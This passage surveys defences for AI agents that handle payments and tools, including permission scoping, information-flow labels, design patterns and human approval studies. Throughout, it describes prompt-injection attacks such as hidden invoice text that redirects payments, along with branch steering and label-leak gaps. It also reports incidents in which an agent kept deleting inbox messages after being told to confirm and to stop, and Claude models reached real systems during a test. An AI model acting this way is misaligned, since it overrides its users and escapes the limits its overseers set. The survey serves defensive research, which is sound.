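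The agent submits its plan to MiniScope, which finds the set of scopes with the lowest total weight that covers the planned calls. The weight of a scope depends on how many operations it allows. The user can then grant the scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuse them. The agent never receives the user's real credentials. It attaches a session token to each call, and MiniScope replaces the token with the real credentials if the call is within the granted scopes.

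This calculation adds only 1 to 6 per cent to the running time. It is harder than it looks because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through more than one branch of its permissions. When Zhu and colleagues asked leading commercial models to choose the scopes instead, the models found the best set only 70 to 83 per cent of the time.

But which set of permissions is best depends on how one measures them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best set is unique. Suppose one scope lets an agent read every calendar and another lets it change a single event. If either would do for the task, neither is simply smaller than the other. Counting the operations each scope allows can rank them, but it gives reading and deleting the same weight.

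Scopes are also too coarse for payments. MiniScope could withhold permission to make transfers, but if the user grants it, MiniScope cannot distinguish a transfer of £84 from one of £8,400. Zhu and colleagues say that their work does not cover attacks within a granted scope, and their evaluation includes no attacks.

### Permission for one exact payment

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, is at the opposite extreme. Suppose a user writes, "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account." OAuth can only grant a general right to make transfers. A narrower scope would not help, because nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance.

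Under PAuth, the user's request goes to each bank as well as to the agent. Chase uses its own model to translate the request into the call it should expect, a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the Citi balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter the figure on the way. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It stops a payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, and asks the user.

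Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 improper calls, which changed a value, used a different tool or skipped a condition. It accepted all the tasks and blocked all the improper calls. Ordinary OAuth permissions let through every call that only changed the amount or recipient.

The result depends on three strong assumptions: the request is unambiguous, the user checks it before sending it, and each bank's model translates it correctly. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause an unnecessary question to the user instead of a wrong payment. PAuth also needs every service to take part, and each would learn what the user asked for. It seems least suited to open-ended requests such as "Do what Alice's email says." No bank could tell from that request what payment to expect, so the user would probably have to approve each payment.

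### Hiding tools until they are needed

Other systems focus on when a tool is available. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into low-risk ones, which by default are read-only, and high-risk ones, which change something. A model assigns the labels before deployment, and an operator can change them. Ordinary code controls which tools are available at each step of the agent's work. A second model judges each high-risk call using a short summary of progress so far.

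The share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo fell from 24.3 to 2.3 per cent. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed rose from 71.1 to 77.1 per cent, apparently because the summaries stopped the agent from repeating itself. The delay was about 1.85 times as long and the cost twice as high.

Most of the remaining successes came from a single attack that asked the agent to visit a website. It worked in about half of the 21 Slack tasks because visiting a page counted as reading, and therefore as low-risk. That label is doubtful, since an agent can leak a secret in the address of the page it requests. Another weakness is that the judge's summary draws on the results of earlier tool calls, so hostile text in those results may be able to influence it.

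In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) replace the judge with conditions in code. People label each tool's risk and specify what must be true before the tool appears. For example, the tool for transferring money stays hidden until a trusted step has recorded that the user confirmed the payment, and an email from a stranger cannot create that record.

The software also favors safer routes to the same goal. It scores each route as the number of steps plus λ times the total risk, where each tool has a risk of 0, 1 or 4 and the operator chooses λ. With λ at 2, one high-risk tool counts as much as eight extra steps, so the software will usually take a longer route that obtains confirmation. With λ at 0.5, a high-risk tool counts as only two extra steps. The software may then choose the short, dangerous route, withhold the tool that route needs and get stuck. This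 happened in half of the tasks that needed a risky tool.

In tests with a simulated agent that obeyed any injection it could, the software with λ at 2 completed every task and no injected high-risk call succeeded. Seven real models gave the same result, while a filter that selected tools only by usefulness let through 25 per cent of attacks on each model. The identical figures suggest that the test measured which tools were visible and very little about the models. An agent cannot call a tool it does not have, so the zero success rate follows almost by definition. The protection fails if an attacker can forge the confirmation, and once a tool is visible, it does not prevent a call with the wrong amount or payee.

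### Comparing the five systems

| System | Who or what writes the rules | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, from the user's request | 39.9% → 1.0% | Roughly unchanged | No figure |
| MiniScope | Services define scopes and the user grants them | Not tested | No figure | No figure |
| AgenTRIM | A model labels the tools and judges risky calls | 24.3% → 2.3% | 71.1% → 77.1% | No figure |
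| PAuth | Each service's model, from the user's request | 0 of 634 calls | 100 of 100 accepted | None |
| Risk-aware gating (Iyer and Babu) | People label tools and set conditions | 100% → 0% | 100% | None, or 50% if badly tuned |

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the systems. Progent and AgenTRIM used the same test with versions of the same model, GPT-4o, but 39.9 per cent of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent in one study and 24.3 per cent in the other. That gap is far larger than the one between 1.0 and 2.3 per cent. The results from PAuth's 634 calls and Iyer and Babu's obedient agent measure different things. The main results also come from attacks that do not adapt to the defence, and such attacks have made many earlier defences look stronger than they were.

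Who writes the rules is a more informative difference. A model can write rules for a task nobody anticipated, but it can also write bad ones. Rules written by people are more predictable but fit each task less closely. Progent allows a combination. The organisation's fixed rules take priority, and no model can override their prohibitions. A bank could fix the £200 cap and the list of payees, and let a model narrow them to £84 and one company. If the model made a mistake, the payment would still have to satisfy the bank's rules.

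### Limits inside the model

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, apply least privilege to the model's own computation. Much of that computation consists of multiplying by large tables of numbers, called matrices. They replace a matrix *W* with the product of two others, *B* and *A*, and then use only the first *g* columns of *B* and rows of *A*:

*W*(*g*) = *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + … + *B*<sub>*g*</sub>*A*<sub>*g*</sub>

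Lowering *g* restricts what the model can compute, and raising it restores the lost abilities. The operator can choose a different setting for each request. The model has to be trained at the lower settings too, because a model trained only at the full setting may behave erratically when part of its computation is missing.

Suppressing chosen abilities in a model addresses a problem that checks on tool calls cannot. If someone asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the answer itself is harmful, and there is no tool call to intercept. Rauba and colleagues report that they could suppress chosen abilities with limited damage to the model's other abilities.

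Limiting a model's abilities is much less useful for controlling payments. Requesting £8,000 takes no more ability than requesting £84, so a model too weak to request the larger amount could not request the smaller one either. The amount an assistant may send depends on the customer's wishes and the bank's rules, which are easier to state and check outside the model.

### Giving agents their own identities

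All these checks depend on knowing who or what is making the request. Many organisations let an agent use an employee's login or a shared account. The payment service receives only the employee's name, so its records cannot show whether the employee or the agent made a payment. Cancelling the agent's access would also lock out the employee. Microsoft (2026), which sells identity services, warns that an agent without a managed identity and a narrowly defined role may be able to reach data it was not meant to access.

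An agent with its own identity can have its own permissions, expiry dates and log entries. But its identity does not show what it is authorized to do. A bank may be certain that a request came from a customer's assistant and still need to know whether the customer authorized it to make the payment. A request should therefore identify both the agent and the person it is acting for.

Agents should also hold few credentials. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan notes that companies often give an agent every credential its role might ever need, and proposes issuing them task by task instead. An agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, even if it is attacked. Expiry also helps, because many OAuth tokens work for whoever holds them, and a thief can use a stolen one until it expires or somebody cancels it.

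### When one agent starts another

Suppose the bank's assistant starts a helper to compare electricity tariffs. If the helper inherits the assistant's credentials, it can make payments even though it only needs read access, and it will also visit websites that the bank does not control. The safer rule is that authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. Surapani and colleagues treat this rule as a mark of a well-formed system.

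In many systems, the agent that delegates work also decides how much authority the helper gets, even though it may already have read hostile text. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system that sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent has seen any files or tool results. When the agent starts a helper, it requests specific permissions, and the surrounding software grants only those within the ceiling. A malicious file might still lead the agent to request too much, but it can't raise the ceiling because that has already been set.

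The rule does not cover a helper that already has more authority than the agent that calls it. A company might have one payments agent that serves all the others. If a travel agent calls it to pay an invoice, a check on the payments agent alone will succeed, because the payments agent has the permission. This is the confused deputy problem again, so the policy decision point needs to check the whole chain, from the employee through the travel agent to the payments agent, and refuse anything the employee could not have authorised. When the employee cancels the task, every credential further down the chain should stop working.

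Standards for the identity and authorisation of software agents are still developing. In February 2026, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper proposing a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to agents. The paper invited comments until early April and does not give organisations a design to follow. Also in February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began a wider initiative on agent standards that includes identity.

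### Authority on paper and in fact

A system can have sensible rules and still grant more access than those rules allow. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for connections to other services with the permissions their tools needed, and found six connections that requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for example, offered only reading, but its permissions covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails. The model had no tool for deleting emails, so the extra permissions would matter mainly if someone stole the token or a developer later added such a tool. Software requested unnecessary permissions before agents existed, and *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) cites a finding that 18.5 per cent of websites' OAuth set-ups request scopes they do not need.

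A more serious case became known in the summer of 2026. Anthropic was testing whether its Claude models could break into computer systems, using simulated targets built by an outside partner. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but it did have access. Anthropic's first report attributed this to a misunderstanding with the partner, while its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the cause as a misconfiguration inside the partner's test environment. The models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and by September Anthropic had identified four such incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

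The sentence about internet access did not restrict the model, which could reach anything the network connection allowed. Anyone who reviewed the instructions would have concluded that it could reach nothing outside the test. The false description made matters worse because, according to the first report, when a search led Claude to real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

Afterwards, Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. It takes much less work to have an ordinary program inside the environment try to contact an outside address before a test begins. The test should not start unless the attempt fails. The check needs repeating after every change to the environment, and when two organisations share the work, one of them has to be responsible for it.

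A bank can test its payment assistant in a similar way. A tester can use the assistant's own credentials to try to pay £201, pay someone not on the list, and send a request straight to the payment service, bypassing the policy decision point. If the last request succeeds, the assistant can make any payment the payment service will accept, and the £200 rule applies only to requests that go through the policy decision point.

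## Separating untrusted text from privileged actions

Suppose the customer's plumber, who is on the list of approved payees, emails a bill for £84 that contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to pay £200. The policy decision point allows the payment because the payee is approved, the amount is within the cap and it is the first payment of the day. The customer's permissions cover the payment, but the instruction came from the plumber. To stop it, the system has to track whose text led to each action.

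### Privilege that falls to the level of the source

In a post on prompt injection and SQL injection, David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: once a model has read text from somebody, it should have no more privileges than that person. For example, a plumber has no right to move money out of a customer's account, so a model that has read the plumber's email should not be able to either.

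Kenneth Biba worked out a very similar rule in 1977, for a secure computer system for the US Department of Defense. Biba wanted to protect information from sabotage, as opposed to disclosure, and gave every program and file an integrity level. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program that reads a file ends up at the lower of the two levels:

new level of the program = min(old level of the program, level of the file)

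From then on, the program can change only files, and call only programs, at or below its new level. Biba proved that information from a low-level file can then never reach a higher-level one, however many programs pass it along.

Biba also saw that under this policy a program can lock itself out of files it needs just by reading something, and that the only remedy is to restart it. An assistant under this rule would lose its payment tool as soon as it opened the plumber's email. Clearing its prompt would restore the tool, but the assistant would no longer know how much to pay. Most later designs therefore have an unprivileged component read the email, which the privileged component never reads.

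### How CaMeL divides the work

Willison proposed such a division in 2023, under the name "dual LLM". CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the university ETH Zurich published in 2025, develops it by having a model write a computer program for each request. It has five parts:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools. It writes the whole program before any tool runs.
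2. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and answers questions about it. It has no tools.
3. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and passes values from one step to the next. The planning model can refer to a value by name but never sees what it contains.
4. Every value carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy for that tool, and refuses the call if they break it.

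Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* how labels combine. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. Similarly, anything computed partly from an untrusted value is untrusted. This resembles Biba's rule, except that each value's trust level falls separately, so one suspicious email does not disable the entire assistant.

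The first three parts protect the plan, meaning which calls run, in what order and under what conditions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) stresses that protecting the plan does not protect the values that pass through it. Only the labels and policies can protect those values.

### An emailed invoice with a hidden instruction

Suppose the customer asks a CaMeL-style assistant to pay the invoice the plumber emailed today. The planning model might write this program:

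```
email  = find_email(sender = "plumber", received = today)
amount = ask_quarantined_model("What is the total due?",
                               email, answer = number)
send_payment(payee = approved_payees["plumber"],
             amount = amount)
```

The email contains a visible request for £84 and hidden instructions for the assistant to pay £200 and then forward the customer's bank statements to another address.

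1. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its contents as untrusted.
2. The quarantined model reads both parts of the email. It may well be fooled, but it has no way to forward anything and can return only a number. Say it returns 200.
3. The interpreter stores 200 under the name "amount" and keeps the untrusted label on it.
4. The program reaches the payment. The payee comes from the customer's own list, which is trusted, but the amount does not.
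5. The interpreter applies the policy for payments.

The bank statements are safe whatever the email contains, because no line of the program forwards anything. Whether the £200 payment goes through depends on the policy. A policy that accepts only trusted amounts would block it, but would also block a legitimate payment of £84, since that figure comes from the same email. A policy that accepts any amount within the cap would let the £200 through. It would be better to compare the amount with a quote the customer saved earlier, if there is one.

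The trace also depends on the program. A different program might have used the quarantined model to get the plumber's account number as well, which would be natural for a first payment to a new supplier. Only the policy check could then stop the customer's money from going to a thief's account.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one of several ways to keep untrusted text away from privileged actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns and applies them to ten kinds of application. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action.

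| Pattern | How it works | A use it suits | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A shop's chatbot that links to orders and settings | Requests the designers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside data | An email and calendar assistant | Changing course after reading something |
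| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Screening CVs or product reviews | Anything the restricted answer cannot express |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a quarantined model that reads the text | A booking assistant | Letting the planner respond to details in the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Email tasks with several steps | Tasks nobody can program beforehand |
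| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | A chatbot that answers from medicine leaflets | A reply that reflects how the user put the question |

The patterns limit different kinds of damage. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each CV, so a candidate who hides an instruction in their own may raise their score but cannot lower anyone else's. Context minimisation deals with a hostile user instead of a hostile document. In one of the paper's examples, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The software turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's words before the model writes the quote.

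Planning before execution is the easiest of the more flexible patterns to add to an existing agent. In *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) divide the work between a planner and an executor, with an optional verifier (a person or a program) that checks the plan before it runs. They also recommend giving the executor only the tools for its current step, so an agent adding up costs has a calculator but cannot send email. If the plan is to find a company report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive, malicious text in the report cannot add a step, but it can still end up in the email.

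A fixed plan also gives little protection if its steps are too powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Hidden text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. This may explain a result in *INFUSE*, which tested a simplified CaMeL-style check on command-line agents. The check fixed its rules from the user's request alone and barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The paper cautions that the result does not extend to every version of CaMeL.

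Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they rely on current kinds of language models. They recommend building agents for specific applications and combining patterns.

### What the separation costs

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, measured security and usefulness with their own system, FIDES. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES chooses one step at a time. It hides a tool's result from the planner only if the result is less trusted than what the planner has already seen. They ran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the model:

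| Agent | Successful attacks, all workplaces | Banking tasks completed | Slack tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The second row is close to Biba's policy and shows the drawback Biba described. When the agent reads a file, its integrity level falls and it can no longer make the payment. FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by keeping untrusted text in quarantine, but it still completes about half as many banking tasks as the unprotected agent.

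A stronger model would help with some of the remaining failures. FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o, because o1 was better at handling values hidden from it. Other failures have nothing to do with the model. In seven of the 16 banking tasks, the right sequence of actions depends on what the data contain, for example when the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. A system designed to stop text in files from directing the agent is expected to fail such tasks.

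There are two reasons to be careful with the zeros. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real bank does not know beforehand which fields attackers will use, so it would have to distrust more of them, and its system would presumably complete fewer tasks. Their policies also checked only whether untrusted text had influenced the decision to make a tool call, not the values in the call. An invoice with a false amount or account number could therefore have passed.

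Tests of CaMeL show a similar trade-off. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks against each defence, found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most. If CaMeL's policies are right, rewording an attack does not help, because the labels depend on where text came from, not on how it reads. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. Switching the checks off to recover those tasks still protects the plan, but leaves amounts and payees unprotected.

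### Tasks that nobody can plan beforehand

These results may still overstate how well CaMeL performs, because most AgentDojo tasks are easy to plan. An agent asked to pay a particular bill, for example, can tell from the request alone that it needs to read a file and then send money. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six of the 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan along the way. (Costa and colleagues count seven in banking alone, but they use a broader definition.) Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes. Each also contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page that the shopper must log in first.

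| Defence, with GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% |
| Marking outside text as data (Spotlighting) | 27.6% | 55.0% |
| Choosing tools at the start (Tool Filter) | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Rules updated during the task (Progent) | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Initial plan with later adjustments (DRIFT) | 0.8% | 30.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, with this model and with the three others in the comparison. However, the test was about as unfavourable to CaMeL as it could be. CaMeL fixes its program at the start, and the tasks were chosen because no program for them can be fixed in advance. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out an obvious way to handle surprises. We can therefore learn little from their results about an assistant that only pays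 invoices, but a lot about one that is supposed to do anything its user asks.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) also criticizes benchmarks without replanning, because they can create a false sense of both security and usefulness. It says models or people will still have to make some decisions, but argues that a well-designed system can keep those decisions narrow. Deciding whether one proposed change to a plan is reasonable is easier than watching everything an agent does.

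Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Even a simple task can unfold in many ways in this setting, so their planner writes a branch in advance for each situation it predicts, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of each program was fallback code that never ran.

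They report keeping up to 57 per cent of a leading model's performance, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. By that measure, the protected version completed 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, but it completed only 31 on the first attempt. The first-attempt result matters because users cannot always retry after an agent has sent an email or bought a ticket.

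### Attacks that give no instructions

Branches create a new weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, a plan might pay an invoice immediately if it is overdue and otherwise leave it for the customer to review. An attacker who writes "overdue" on the invoice can make the program take the payment branch that the planning model wrote, without injecting any instructions.

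FIDES has a related difficulty. It can let the planner see a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model, because a single bit is too small to carry an injected instruction. But that answer can still determine whether a payment goes out.

In experiments, Foerster and colleagues used fake cookie banners to steer agents to the wrong website, and cross-checks by a second model did not reliably prevent this. They had left out CaMeL's policy checks because the same click could log in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is on the screen.

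*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) describes COBRA, a system that fixes in advance which values and destinations each branch may use, so a branch for closing a cookie banner cannot lead to an unknown site. In the cases that all the baselines shared, attacks succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time against an ordinary agent, 87.8 per cent against the adapted CaMeL, and never against COBRA. COBRA retained 97 per cent utility when there was no attack. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, so an attacker who studies COBRA may do better. The equivalent for payments is to fix the payee and maximum amount for the "overdue" branch. This still grants a permission, but a much narrower one than a general right to pay.

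### Gaps in the labels

Labels protect data only if they follow it everywhere, and Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL's labels do not. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich", then changes it to "not rich" unless the customer's balance is high. When the balance is high, the line that changes the marker never runs, so CaMeL never labels the marker as secret. The program can then send the marker to a stranger, who learns that the balance is high. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s, but it is easy to reintroduce.

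A second gap is outside the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL can try again, and whether the program was blocked may reveal one bit about the secret. A one-bit leak is usually tolerable, but ordinary code without labels controls the retries, so an attacker could extract the whole secret a bit at a time. Both gaps concern leaks of private data and neither sends money to the wrong person, but they show that a sound idea can still be implemented with flaws.

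Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes it on. They gave a computer-checked proof that secret data cannot influence public results except by affecting whether the program finishes. A programmer can still declare an untrusted value trustworthy, but has to do it explicitly, where a reviewer can find it. An agent written in the language resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It also completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, which suggests that CaMeL fails some tasks because of its particular design and that this loss is avoidable.

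Agents with memory need labels that last longer than one request. If an assistant saves a note from the plumber's email on Monday and reads it on Friday, the note may look like the assistant's own work. *SPA* (2026) keeps the original labels on saved data and, like CaMeL, writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The planner can refer to the note on Friday without seeing its contents.

### What the guarantees leave out

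These systems do not check whether a statement is true. If the plumber sends a bill for work that never happened, the program still reads the right email, extracts the right total and pays the right account. The labels can show that the figure came from the plumber, but the customer has to check whether anybody repaired the boiler. The same limit applies to text that a person will read. Costa and colleagues do not count hidden text that only alters a summary as a successful attack, although a misleading summary could lead someone to make a bad payment by hand.

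The systems also trust the user's request. If the customer asks to pay the builder but means the plumber, the planning model will write an error-free program that pays the builder. If the customer copies the plumber's email into the chat and adds "please deal with this", the hidden line reaches the planning model as part of the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that most of their patterns do not prevent this.

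Somebody also has to write a policy for every tool, and the only guarantee is that the software will enforce that policy. If the policy treats all email from the company's own domain as trusted, the software will also treat email from an attacker who has taken over one employee's account as trusted.

A model can follow good policies and still make a poor decision. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because outsiders could have written them. The agent never looked at the descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

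## Human approval, monitoring and reversal

The customer knows whether the plumber repaired the boiler, which no label or policy can establish. The bank's software could therefore hold the £84 payment until the customer agrees to it. Human approval, in which a person has to agree before a particular action goes ahead, may catch problems that the other safeguards miss. However, people approve many actions they would have refused had they understood them, and how many depends partly on the design of the approval step.

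### What makes an approval step effective

Suppose hidden text in a plumber's email has led the model to request a £200 payment. If the model also writes the approval message, the customer may read "Shall I pay the plumber's bill, as you asked?" and agree. The application should write the message from the intercepted tool call and show the payee, the amount and the email the amount came from. The approval should be valid only for that exact call.

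The approver also needs enough knowledge and time to judge the request. A customer who remembers a quote for £84 will probably notice a request for £200, but a clerk in an accounts department needs to see the quote next to the request. The clerk must also be free to refuse, because one whose manager complains about every late payment will soon learn to approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that people who approve one request after another may be tired or under pressure to deliver rather than increasingly trusting.

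A refusal must also block other ways of getting the same result. The same study notes that agents look for another way to do the task after a denial, and Chen and colleagues point out that an approval rule can cover one route to a result and leave another open. The rule should therefore apply to every way money can leave the account.

Finally, the model must not be able to change the rule that calls for approval. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text in the prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. If nobody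 is there to approve an action, the safe result is to refuse it. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, Claude Code refuses by default in runs started from a script, unless a user's rule allows the call.

### What the approver sees

An approver may need more than an exact description of the next action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden text in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and the approver would have to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

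Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact call, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
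| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. People had to decide for themselves whether that broke the user's limits, and could open the log entries behind the statement. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

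Commercial products mostly resemble the upper half of the table. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of these products' approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, and that some show only "Allow this action?" A user can see the exact command and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

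### Which actions need approval

The six agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For a payment assistant, the result might look like this:

| Action | Impact | Likelihood of error | Reversible? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a transaction as groceries | Very low | Fairly high | Yes | Runs freely |
| Pay an approved payee within the cap | Moderate | Low | Usually | Runs freely, and the bank notifies the customer |
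| Pay a new payee | High | Moderate | Often not | Needs approval |
| Raise its own payment limit | Very high | Low | Not the payments that follow | Forbidden |

Likelihood should get the least weight of the three because it helps predict accidental errors, such as wrong labels, but not what an attacker will choose.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs in which coding agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. The agents always need approval to submit a job. They also need it to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because that directory holds the files that set their permissions. The six agencies would go further by prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges at all.

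### How people approve in practice

Researchers knew long before language models that people are poor at this kind of checking. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Hossain and colleagues cite studies from 2010 and 2012 that found that people accept consent messages that look like familiar boilerplate, and that few read or understand the permissions an app requests during installation. Earlier work found that people pay less attention to a warning each time it reappears, and monitor automatic systems less closely when busy with something else.

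With agents, the same problem is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they think harder about a plan than about a single command, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. Some 62 per cent of users have at some point stopped prompts by bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

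Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used this result to justify a new default in a product it sells. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, real users could do much better than the testers and still miss most dangerous commands.

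*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, in which 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61 per cent. It was higher among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents than among those who did not (70 against 43 per cent). This is perhaps because they use agents more, though adjusting for how often and how long they had used them did not remove the difference. Developers working on safety-critical systems also approved without close review more often for six of the seven types of action. The sample is not representative, but the survey gives little support to the idea that people will take more care simply because the stakes are higher.

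Asking people to set rules beforehand may not solve the problem of fatigue. Yan compared three arrangements among 113 people without a software background, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In one group, people were asked to approve each action. In another, a model reviewed each action, and in the third, people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The third group let through about 60 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with roughly 40 per cent in the first group and 46 per cent in the second. The third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they mostly said yes when asked.

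People did much better in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were excessive. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones, which is more like real work.

### Can a person approve everything?

The six agencies tell organisations to require human approval before agents take high-impact actions or actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, seems to take a different view. In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and that finance may need more sophisticated forms of governance and accountability.

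The two positions are compatible as worded, because Breeden was talking about *all* actions and the agencies about high-impact ones. They conflict when high-impact actions are also frequent or fast. Breeden's subjects were payments and trading, where an agent might place an order and cancel it before a person had read the first line of an approval prompt. Even at an office pace, 200 approvals a day would take nearly two hours at 33 seconds each, the median for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. The approver would probably catch much less by the end than at the start.

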